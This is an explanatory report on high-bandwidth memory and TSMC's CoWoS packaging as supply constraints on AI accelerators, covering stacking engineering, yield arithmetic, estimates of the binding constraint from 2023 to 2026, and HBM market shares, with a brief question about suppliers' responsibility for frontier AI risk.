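# High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as chokepoints for AI computing power, and the responsibility of the firms that supply them

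## What are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and why do leading AI chips need them?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a kind of computer memory that stacks up to sixteen thin memory chips right beside the processor that uses them. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the memory to the processor in a single unit, with far denser wiring than a circuit board allows. The main AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models) from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon need both. Few firms can supply either, and their output has at times limited how many accelerators anyone could make. Whether those suppliers share responsibility for what accelerators make possible depends in part on how necessary the two inputs are, which is first of all an engineering question.

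### Inside one accelerator

Nvidia says its B300 chip, also called Blackwell Ultra, has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Each is about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose in one shot. A link between them carries 10 terabytes (TB) of data a second, so software can treat the pair as one processor. Eight stacks of HBM sit beside them. Each stack contains twelve dies of a special form of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers and phones. Each stack stores 36 gigabytes (GB), for a total of 288 GB, and the eight together can deliver 8 TB a second to the logic dies.

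Every stack also has a base die at the bottom that handles traffic in and out. So one B300 contains 96 DRAM dies, eight base dies and two logic dies, and all of them have to work.

A layer beneath the dies connects them. For *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), TechInsights took apart the B300's sister chip, the B200, which has the same arrangement of two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Its connecting layer is made with a version of CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), the advanced packaging process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Small slivers of silicon, set into a larger moulded sheet, carry the densest wiring. The B300 very probably uses the same layer.

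### How manufacturers build a stack

Extra HBM capacity has to come from stacking memory chips upwards, because there is little room around the processor. HBM has to sit directly against the processor, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that only two of the processor's four sides are free for it, because the other two carry connections to the outside.

The memory maker SK hynix described how it makes high-bandwidth memory at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 (ServeTheHome, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). The company etches narrow holes into a wafer of DRAM and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, vertical connections that will carry power and data from one die to the next. It then adds wiring layers, grinds the wafer thin, finishes its back side, and cuts it into dies. Finally, it stacks the dies on a base die and tests the finished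 stack.

The vias take up room that could otherwise hold memory cells. According to SemiAnalysis, an ordinary SK hynix DRAM die holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 die holds 0.16. A gigabyte of that HBM therefore uses almost twice as much silicon.

The dies are also very thin, at 30 to 50 microns according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, or less than half the thickness of a sheet of office paper. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) explains that a stack can be no taller than a logic wafer, which is 775 microns thick, because a cooling plate has to lie flat across both the logic dies and the memory. Adding layers therefore requires thinner dies and narrower gaps between them. Thin silicon warps, and SK hynix says warping and filling the narrower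 gaps are the main difficulties in its sixteen-layer stacks. In August 2026, customers were still running qualification tests on those stacks, while twelve-layer HBM4 was in mass production.

Manufacturers bond the layers in one of two ways. The first uses heat and pressure to bond each die onto a film that fills the gap. In the second, which SK hynix uses, a machine places all the dies, melts the solder between them in a single pass and then fills the gaps with moulding compound. The film method conducts heat better than the moulding method but works poorly with warped dies. A third technique, hybrid bonding, joins copper directly to copper without solder bumps, which would leave room for twenty or more layers. SK hynix does not expect to need it before HBM5, two product generations away.

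One irreparable defect in one die ruins the whole stack, as Semiconductor Engineering points out. If, for illustration, each layer has a 99% chance of being sound once it is in place, a twelve-layer stack works 89% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times) and a sixteen-layer stack 85%. At 95% per layer, the figures fall to 54% and 44%. Eight stacks then go into one accelerator. If nobody tested the stacks first, then even at 99% per layer only 38% of accelerators would have eight good twelve-layer stacks, and each failure would also waste two expensive logic dies. Manufacturers therefore test twice, choosing known-good dies before stacking and known-good stacks before packaging. A factory's output depends on its accumulated skill in raising those percentages, as well as on the number of machines it owns.

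### From HBM to HBM4

Ma and Patterson (2026) list six generations of high-bandwidth memory in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Their figures are maximums, and products often ship below them. For example, the stacks in a B300 each run at about 1,000 GB a second.

| Generation | Year | Data lines per stack | Gigabits per second per line | GB per second per stack | Most dies per stack | Nvidia chip |
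|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | Rubin |

For ten years the HBM interface stayed at 1,024 data lines, and bandwidth rose because each line got faster. HBM4, a standard the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, doubles the number of lines to 2,048. Each line can run at up to 8 gigabits a second, which gives a total of about 2 TB a second. According to StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025), HBM4 also doubles the number of independent channels from 16 to 32, so a processor can fetch data from more places at once.

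HBM4 doubles the number of lines leaving the stack, but the stack's footprint has barely grown. SK hynix's version has more than 20,000 vias and 16,148 tiny solder bumps on a base of roughly 13 by 11 millimetres. Manufacturers used to make the base die with the same process as the DRAM above it, but *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes HBM4's move to the kind of process used for processors.

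Accelerators with HBM4 are already on sale. Nvidia lists its Rubin chip with 288 GB of HBM4 and 19.2 TB a second of bandwidth. That is the same capacity as the B300 with 2.4 times the bandwidth, which suggests the designers saw bandwidth as the more pressing shortage. In June 2026, SK hynix began shipping samples of the next version, HBM4E, which runs at up to 16 gigabits a second per line, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026).

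### How CoWoS joins the pieces

TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process is named for the order of its steps. TSMC puts chips on a wafer, cuts up the wafer, and puts the pieces on a substrate. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (2023), by Hu, Liang and other TSMC engineers, describes steps in this process, and WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* adds the third.

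1. TSMC first makes the interposer, a flat layer of silicon with several levels of fine copper wiring and its own vertical vias. This happens in a chip factory, with chip-making equipment.
2. Machines set tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer while it is still part of a whole wafer. Micro-bumps of solder, 30 to 60 microns apart, make the connections.
3. TSMC thins the wafer from below until the ends of the vias show, then forms larger solder bumps on them.
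4. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own logic dies and memory.
5. TSMC attaches each module to a package substrate, a small organic board that spreads the connections out to a spacing an ordinary circuit board can accept.

Conventional packaging mounts dies directly on the organic substrate, without an interposer. That works well for chips with a modest number of connections. But the eight stacks of a B300 have 8,192 data lines in total, and Rubin's have 16,384, all crossing a short strip next to the logic dies. Bumps on an organic substrate must be further apart, and doubling the distance between them leaves room for only a quarter as many in the same area. The substrate also has coarser wiring. The silicon in CoWoS carries copper lines less than a micron wide, while the organic interposer that TSMC offers as a coarser alternative has 2-micron lines, according to TSMC's *CoWoS*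 product page, and a standard substrate is coarser still.

Moving the memory farther from the processor, onto the circuit board, makes data transfer slower and uses more power. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, an HBM4 stack delivers 41 GB a second per watt, while a standard DDR5 module, the plug-in memory in ordinary servers, delivers 4.

A new variant of HBM4, called SPHBM4, would reduce the dependence on advanced packaging but not on HBM, since it uses the same DRAM dies. 01net's *New JEDEC SPHBM4 Standard Enables HBM4-Class Bandwidth on Organic Substrates* describes a different base die that replaces HBM4's 2,048 data signals with 512 that run four times as fast. With fewer signals, the bumps can be further apart, and the stack can go on an organic substrate without an interposer. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) says that SPHBM4 adds delay and power use, and that the timeline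 for adoption is unclear.

Interposers are also hard to make large enough. A lithography machine can print an area of about 830 square millimetres at once, and a package with several large logic dies and eight memory stacks needs around three times that. TSMC can stitch exposures together, but Hu and colleagues report that going beyond four is slow and the joins are hard to align. Large interposers also waste more silicon, because a single flaw spoils the whole piece. Even ignoring losses at the round edge, a standard 300-millimetre wafer could hold at most 28 interposers of 2,500 square millimetres. These problems were the argument for CoWoS-L, which confines the finest wiring to small silicon bridges that TSMC can test individually and embed in moulding compound. Hu and colleagues' trial package had three logic dies, eight memory stacks and more than ten bridges, and volume production of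 CoWoS-L began in 2024.

### Why bandwidth matters so much

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to use the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training. The weights are far too big to keep on the logic dies, so they are stored in memory and have to be moved to the dies again for every token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits how many tokens the accelerator can produce per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives this limit as bandwidth divided by the size of the weights.

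At 8 TB a second, a B300 can read the weights of a 100 GB model about 80 times a second. Generating each token requires one full read, so the chip can produce at most about 80 tokens a second. If the same logic dies used ordinary server memory, the limit would fall to about 6 tokens a second, since a DDR5 module supplies 51 GB a second by Ma and Patterson's figures and twelve of them supply about 0.6 TB. A model that generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need about four minutes with the B300's memory and most of an hour with the DDR5 modules.

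Faster logic dies would not help. If each weight is one byte, 100 GB holds 100 billion weights, and each needs one multiplication and one addition. The B300 can do 5 million billion such operations a second at that precision, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.04 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds. The logic dies would be calculating only about 0.3% of the time.

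The most important of the example's three simplifications is that it serves one request at a time. In practice operators batch requests, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for many users. By the figures above, about 300 simultaneous requests would keep the logic dies fully busy. But each conversation also has its own cache of intermediate results, which takes up memory and which the chip must reread for every token. *BOOST* (2026) puts this cache at 1 GB per user for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a context of 32,000 tokens. At that rate 188 users would fill the rest of the B300's memory, and each pass would read all 288 GB in 36 milliseconds. The chip would then produce about 5,200 tokens a second in total, or around 28 per user, which is far more than it could produce without batching but is still limited by memory bandwidth.

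The example also assumes that the chip reads every weight for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts, so the chip reads much less for a single request. Finally, the example assumes that the model fits in one accelerator's memory. DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights, more than two B300s can hold. Operators have to split such models across several chips, which combines the chips' bandwidth but requires them to exchange data.

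Real speeds fall short of the theoretical limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed small models on four Nvidia chips, one request at a time. On the L4, a cheap card with 0.3 TB a second of bandwidth, one model ran at about 81% of the limit. On the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, the same model reached only 27%, so it ran roughly four times as fast. Part of the shortfall is the fixed time the host computer takes to launch each small piece of work. That overhead should matter less with a 100 GB model than with Chen's, which had about 15 GB of weights, but the ratio of 80 to 6 is best read as an upper bound on the gain from HBM.

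Training differs somewhat because it handles many tokens in parallel. So does the first phase of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt, and Ma and Patterson class that phase as often limited by arithmetic speed. Training still needs memory for much more than the weights. Developers also now train models partly by having them generate long answers and then scoring these, and generating answers token by token requires high memory bandwidth.

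Two American chip firms, Groq and Cerebras, tried to do without HBM by keeping whole models in SRAM, a memory on the processor itself that is faster but takes up much more space per bit. Ma and Patterson judge that language models soon outgrew SRAM, and both firms had to add external DRAM. Patel and Singh cite a Groq installation that ran a 70-billion-parameter model and generated text about ten times as fast as an H100, but needed 576 chips. Nvidia now sells Groq racks for use alongside its Rubin accelerators, which have HBM.

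### A conditional question

This engineering does not by itself make anyone blameworthy. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use accelerators to develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Some researchers, including people at those labs, believe this work puts the public at serious risk, up to and including human extinction, and some of them think it wrong to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. Others consider the danger remote, or accept that it is real but think that the benefits justify it or that it is better for careful developers to take part than to leave the work to careless ones. If frontier development does wrongly impose a serious risk, it is fair to ask whether the firms that make HBM and do the packaging bear responsibility comparable to that of the labs and of chip designers such as Nvidia. That question does not arise for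 someone who thinks the risk is small or permissible to impose, because on either view there is no wrong for the suppliers to be complicit in.

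## Which component has limited the number of AI chips, and when?

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Total output is therefore set by the input whose supply is enough for the fewest accelerators, which is called the binding constraint.

In a hypothetical year, chip factories produce logic dies for 1.6 million accelerators, packaging lines can assemble 1.2 million, and memory makers ship 8 million HBM stacks. Each accelerator needs eight stacks, so memory limits production to 1.0 million accelerators.

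| Millions of accelerators | Logic allows | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% more packaging | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% more memory | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Adding packaging capacity alone produces no more accelerators. Adding 30% more memory produces only 20% more accelerators, because packaging capacity then limits output to 1.2 million, leaving 800,000 memory stacks unused.

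Companies hold stocks of dies and memory, so a shortage may take months to reduce the output of finished chips. The proportions of components needed also change from one product to the next. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of HBM and its later B300 has 288 GB, so the memory for two million H200s equips just under one million B300s. Memory can therefore become the limit even while its supply is growing. Different accelerators also use different production lines, so one designer may be short of memory while another is short of packaging.

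### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that chips from the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. This suggested to Epoch that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

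Nobody publishes these shares, so Epoch had to estimate both the supply of each input and the amount the four designers used.

| Input | Source of the supply estimate | Time before the chip ships | Supply for 2025's chips | Used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue divided by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up to include other makers | about 16 weeks | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
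| HBM | Micron's estimates of the whole market: $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 | at least 8 weeks | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS | Outside estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year | about 8 weeks | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

The time lags matter because supply was growing fast. A chip that shipped in January 2025 contained logic dies made in about September 2024 and was packaged in about November. Epoch therefore compared 2025's chips with the logic made from September 2024 to August 2025, and with the memory and packaging available from November 2024 to November 2025. Counting capacity over calendar 2025 instead would have made the packaging supply look larger, at about 645,000 wafers based on the midpoints of Epoch's capacity figures.

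To estimate use, Epoch worked out how many chips each designer sold, mostly from company revenue and estimated prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it added an allowance for growing inventories, since unsold chips also use memory and packaging. It then converted the chip counts into quantities of wafers and memory, using the size of each chip's dies, the number that fit on a wafer, the share that work, and the gigabytes of HBM in each package.

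Many of these inputs are guesses within a range, so Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and recalculates the shares. Each input had a triangular distribution, so values near the best guess were the most likely to be drawn and values at the ends of the range the least likely. The published shares are the medians of these runs, with 90% confidence intervals.

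The simulation cannot correct input ranges that are wrong, and Epoch lists several reasons they could be. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, not single chips, which makes sales hard to infer when two generations are on the market together. Die sizes and yields come partly from analysts and media reports. Epoch also had to assume what Nvidia's and AMD's inventories contained. It treated raw materials as mainly HBM, and assumed that half of the unfinished chips were bare logic dies and the other half already had their memory and packaging. It left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so it probably understates what those two companies used.

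These weaknesses could change a share by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 12% and 90%, since Epoch's figure for logic would have to be wrong by a factor of seven.

### Why a high share does not prove a constraint

The weaker step in the argument is the inference from the four designers' high share of HBM purchases to the claim that HBM limited the number of AI chips. HBM has few buyers outside AI, so the four designers would have bought nearly all the HBM sold in 2025 even if memory makers had left a third of their HBM lines idle. Epoch measures HBM supply by sales in dollars, not by how much the factories could have made, so idle lines would not show up in its figure.

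The CoWoS figure is better evidence because Epoch did estimate capacity for CoWoS, and a share close to 100% means the lines were nearly full. But TSMC chooses how many lines to build. If it built just enough to package the logic and memory it expected, the lines would be full even though packaging wasn't what limited output.

AI chips used only 12% of advanced logic production, but that doesn't prove there was spare capacity. Makers of phones, PCs and networking chips used most of the rest, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the factories as heavily used. Epoch still calls logic a "softer" constraint in 2024 and 2025, because an AI chip designer who needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them. A designer who needed more CoWoS packaging mostly had to outbid other AI chip designers, which affected who got the accelerators but had little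 effect on how many were made.

How buyers respond to shortages is more telling than their share. According to Epoch, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, and even for the lithography machines those lines would use. Companies do not normally finance a supplier's factory when they can already buy enough of its product.

### From packaging to memory, 2023 to 2025

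Packaging was the first of the three to run short. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the industry was short of CoWoS packaging capacity, not of AI chips themselves. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and expected new capacity to ease the problem in about a year and a half. In July 2024 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company still could not meet demand and hoped to do so in 2025 or 2026.

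Epoch's quarterly estimates begin in 2024 and fit Liu's forecast fairly well. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. As TSMC added lines during 2025, the designers' share fell to 80–85%, and Epoch dates the end of the packaging bottleneck to that period. Epoch's other study gives a higher share, over 90% for 2025 as a whole, which suggests that such estimates can be off by several percentage points.

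The supply of memory tightened as packaging became easier to get. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising until they were taking nearly all of it in the second half of the year. Part of that rise is not evidence of scarcity, because it came from US export controls that had removed Chinese buyers from the market. But demand also rose steeply. The four designers' spending on chip components went from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an accelerator's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

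All three HBM makers had effectively sold out when Epoch published these figures in May 2026, and Epoch expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

There is a good case that memory overtook packaging as the tighter limit on AI chips in 2025. The evidence is mainly one group's estimates and the behaviour of HBM buyers. On TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, however, management called capacity for AI very tight in both chipmaking and packaging, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. Packaging had probably eased only in comparison with 2024.

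### The 3-nanometre shortage of 2026

The supply of logic chips became a firm constraint when AI accelerators moved to the factories that made the newest phone chips. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. TSMC began selling its 3-nanometre process in 2023, and for the first years it was used mainly for phone and PC chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips used an improved version of the older 5-nanometre process.

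In 2026 the main accelerator families converged on the 3-nanometre process. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, list Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X. The other processors and the network chips in Nvidia's newest racks use the same process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch's 12% is not directly comparable, since it covered 3- to 5-nanometre wafers together and counted only the accelerators of four companies. But AI's share is clearly rising, which undermines Epoch's reason for calling logic a soft constraint. If the 2027 estimate is right, AI firms trying to outbid phone makers for 3-nanometre wafers would find few left to buy.

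Phone chips still account for 437,000 of 2026's 3-nanometre wafers in SemiAnalysis's model, and some of those could go to AI chips instead. Moving 5% of them to AI would yield about 100,000 more Rubin chips or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7, and moving 25% would yield about 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million TPUs. Chiam and colleagues think some of this could happen, because higher memory prices are making phones more expensive and reducing sales. They add that the extra AI chips would still need memory and packaging.

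TSMC cannot quickly add 3-nanometre capacity because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space used for chipmaking, and must construct new buildings first. It was also slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but according to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC's yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years from March 2026, even though it is running its 3-nanometre lines beyond their nominal capacity.

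TSMC's executives agree that the shortage is severe. In January 2026, they told investors that TSMC's own wafers, not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below exceeded supply by more than the 30% to 50% that many assumed. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big".

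Three months later, the gap between supply and demand was no smaller. Wei said in October that customers were still raising their orders as TSMC expanded, and that it was impossible to tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). The next factories to start production should be TSMC's second Arizona plant, which it has brought forward to the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*).

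Memory is also still scarce, and Chiam and colleagues call it the next big constraint if the logic shortage eases. HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, more than its lower density alone would explain, and they expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Designers are also putting more HBM in each chip. Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell.

Memory makers also have less reason to favour HBM now. It used to be much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but the shortage has raised DRAM prices so much that margins on ordinary DRAM are now close to or above those on HBM contracts. AI firms that want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it when the makers negotiate prices for 2027.

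Weak sales of phones and PCs would free only some of the factory capacity that HBM needs. In SemiAnalysis's model, a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, counted in bits. But HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the same capacity could meet only about a quarter of that demand. SemiAnalysis expects a smaller fall, of 10–15%, and thinks the memory makers have already planned for it.

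### Is packaging still a limit?

Observers disagree about how much packaging limits the number of AI chips in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues put CoWoS under the heading "Tight but Easing" and named chip and memory factories as the dominant bottleneck. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make, and that customers could send some of the packaging work to other firms.

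In July, Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." TSMC's CoWoS packaging was still in short supply in September, along with its 3- and 2-nanometre processes, as Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel, which sells a rival packaging technology called EMIB, so he had a motive to sound too busy to mind. But the admission was also awkward for a supplier, and Wei gave a specific reason for welcoming Intel's packaging. He said customers who used it could package more of TSMC's wafers, so TSMC would sell more wafers. That makes sense only if some customers were short of packaging and not of logic chips.

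Both accounts can be right, because the limit differs from chip to chip. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026. A shortage of 3-nanometre wafers could hold back Rubin, but Blackwell does not use the 3-nanometre process, so its limit had to be packaging, memory or the older logic lines. TSMC has been converting some of the machines on those older lines to 3 nanometres. The limit also changes over time. Wei told investors that TSMC's bottleneck is sometimes in chipmaking and sometimes in packaging, that the company invests wherever it finds one, and that machines for testing chips had also run short.

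A price rise would be further evidence that packaging still limits the number of AI chips. In October 2026 TSMC was considering charging up to 20% more for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which relied on a report by TrendForce. TSMC had not confirmed the plan. A supplier with idle lines would struggle to impose such an increase, but scarce packaging capacity may not be the only reason for it. Wei had said in July that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its own equipment, and the October report cited longer waits for machines.

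Logic, memory and packaging were probably all close to their limits in late 2026. In the invented example, all three columns would have nearly the same number, so a large increase in only one would add few chips. SemiAnalysis has the better case on which shortage will take longest to fix, because packaging lines depend on machines that arrive in seven to nine months, while a new 3-nanometre logic factory ordered in 2026 will not produce chips until 2028.

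### How fast CoWoS has grown

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so every figure comes from outside analysts or its equipment suppliers. Epoch's figures cover the years to 2025. For later years, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relays what equipment suppliers told DIGITIMES in July. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives a plan reported in September, and TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports a forecast by the Japanese bank Mizuho.

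| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 (expected) | 130,000–140,000 | AsiaAI.FYI; TechNews |
| 2027 (planned) | at least 200,000, perhaps 240,000–260,000 | 东方财富网 |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Capacity will have grown eight- to tenfold in three years if the 2026 figure holds. TSMC has also exceeded its plans, which originally called for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Projections for later years differ more, since some suppliers hope to see in 2027 the capacity that the September report gives as the target for 2028.

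Nearly all future growth in CoWoS output has to come from new production lines. Yields have passed 98%, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026), so eliminating every remaining defect would raise output by only about 2%.

TSMC's CoWoS capacity would still fall short of forecast demand in 2026 and 2027. In July 2026, after surveying TSMC's supply chain, Morgan Stanley forecast demand of 1.38 million wafers in 2026, more than half of it from Nvidia, and 2.68 million in 2027. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 during 2026, TSMC would produce about 1.2 million wafers that year, 13% less than demand. In 2027 the shortfall would be about 26% if capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month by December, or 15% if it reaches 250,000.

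Those gaps may be overstated, because other firms can do some of the packaging and customers have reasons to ask for more than they will need. Wei told investors that each customer gives an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He said TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

Wafer counts also overstate the growth in finished accelerators, because packages are getting bigger. A wafer has room for 28 packages of 2,500 square millimetres, but at most 17 of the largest that TSMC now makes in volume, which are five times the size of a single lithography exposure. TSMC is also developing packages the size of nine and fourteen exposures. If the whole industry moved from 2,500-square-millimetre packages to the five-exposure ones while capacity doubled from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers a month, the number of packages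 would rise by only about a fifth. Each would hold more logic and memory, so computing power would grow faster than the number of packages, but only if factories could make enough logic and memory chips to fill the extra space.

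## Who makes these components, and how quickly could others replace them?

SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in leading accelerators. TSMC does most of the packaging. Chip designers short of either have had strong reasons to find other suppliers or to design chips that need less of it. Their progress by late 2026 is therefore good evidence of how replaceable these firms are.

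### The three memory makers

SK hynix has led the HBM market for years, but Samsung is catching up fast. The table shows estimates of HBM revenue by the market researcher Counterpoint, as reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) and *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Micron's figure for 2025 is the remainder after subtracting the other two firms' figures from the total.

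| Share of HBM revenue | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may since have taken first place. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based its estimates on South Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company makes or packages its HBM.

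The two sets of estimates are inconsistent, though. Bernstein's growth rates for the quarter (33% for Samsung, 11% for SK hynix) imply that the firms' sales were almost equal in the second quarter, when Counterpoint estimated that SK hynix sold 50% more than Samsung. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's second-quarter shares would still leave SK hynix about 25% ahead. Samsung's lead is better supported as a forecast for 2027 than as an estimate for that quarter. Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest supplier in 2027, and the bank UBS expects it to ship 41% of all HBM that year, measured in bits, against 39% for SK hynix.

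Samsung recovered with HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses. It used a newer type of DRAM than its rivals did, which risked poor yields, and made the base die in its own 4-nanometre logic factory. Samsung began commercial shipments in February 2026.

SK hynix began mass-production shipments of HBM4 to Nvidia later, at the end of June, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026). By October the company was delivering twelve-layer stacks on the schedule agreed with customers, and it expected HBM4 to outsell the previous generation, HBM3E, in the fourth quarter.

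Micron announced in March 2026 that it was making HBM4 for Rubin in volume, but it is probably the smallest of Rubin's three HBM4 suppliers. When Nvidia wanted to change the mix of HBM4 it was buying, it sent requests to Samsung and SK hynix, according to *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026).

### Why supply grows slowly

Very high prices have so far produced little extra memory. Total DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times that of a year earlier, but bits shipped grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint doesn't expect most major new factories to start production until 2028.

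SK hynix is somewhat ahead of that. Its M15X plant should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first phase of its new Yongin site should be in full operation in 2027. The company plans to double its memory capacity over five years, or about 15% a year, but it expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027 alone. Better manufacturing processes can close some of the gap by fitting more bits on each wafer. But SK hynix told investors in October that this gain is shrinking and that adding factories will not increase supply proportionally (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

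The faster way to get more HBM is to take wafers away from ordinary DRAM, but each extra gigabyte of HBM uses wafer capacity that could have made about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for servers, phones and PCs. In October 2025, SK hynix told investors that memory makers' preference for HBM was constraining the supply of general-purpose chips (The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025)).

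The space that vertical connections take up on each die accounts for a factor of about 1.85. Stacking losses alone could account for the remaining factor of 1.6. If each layer had a 96% chance of working after it was stacked, only 61% of twelve-layer stacks would work, so a maker would need about 1.6 times as many dies for each good stack.

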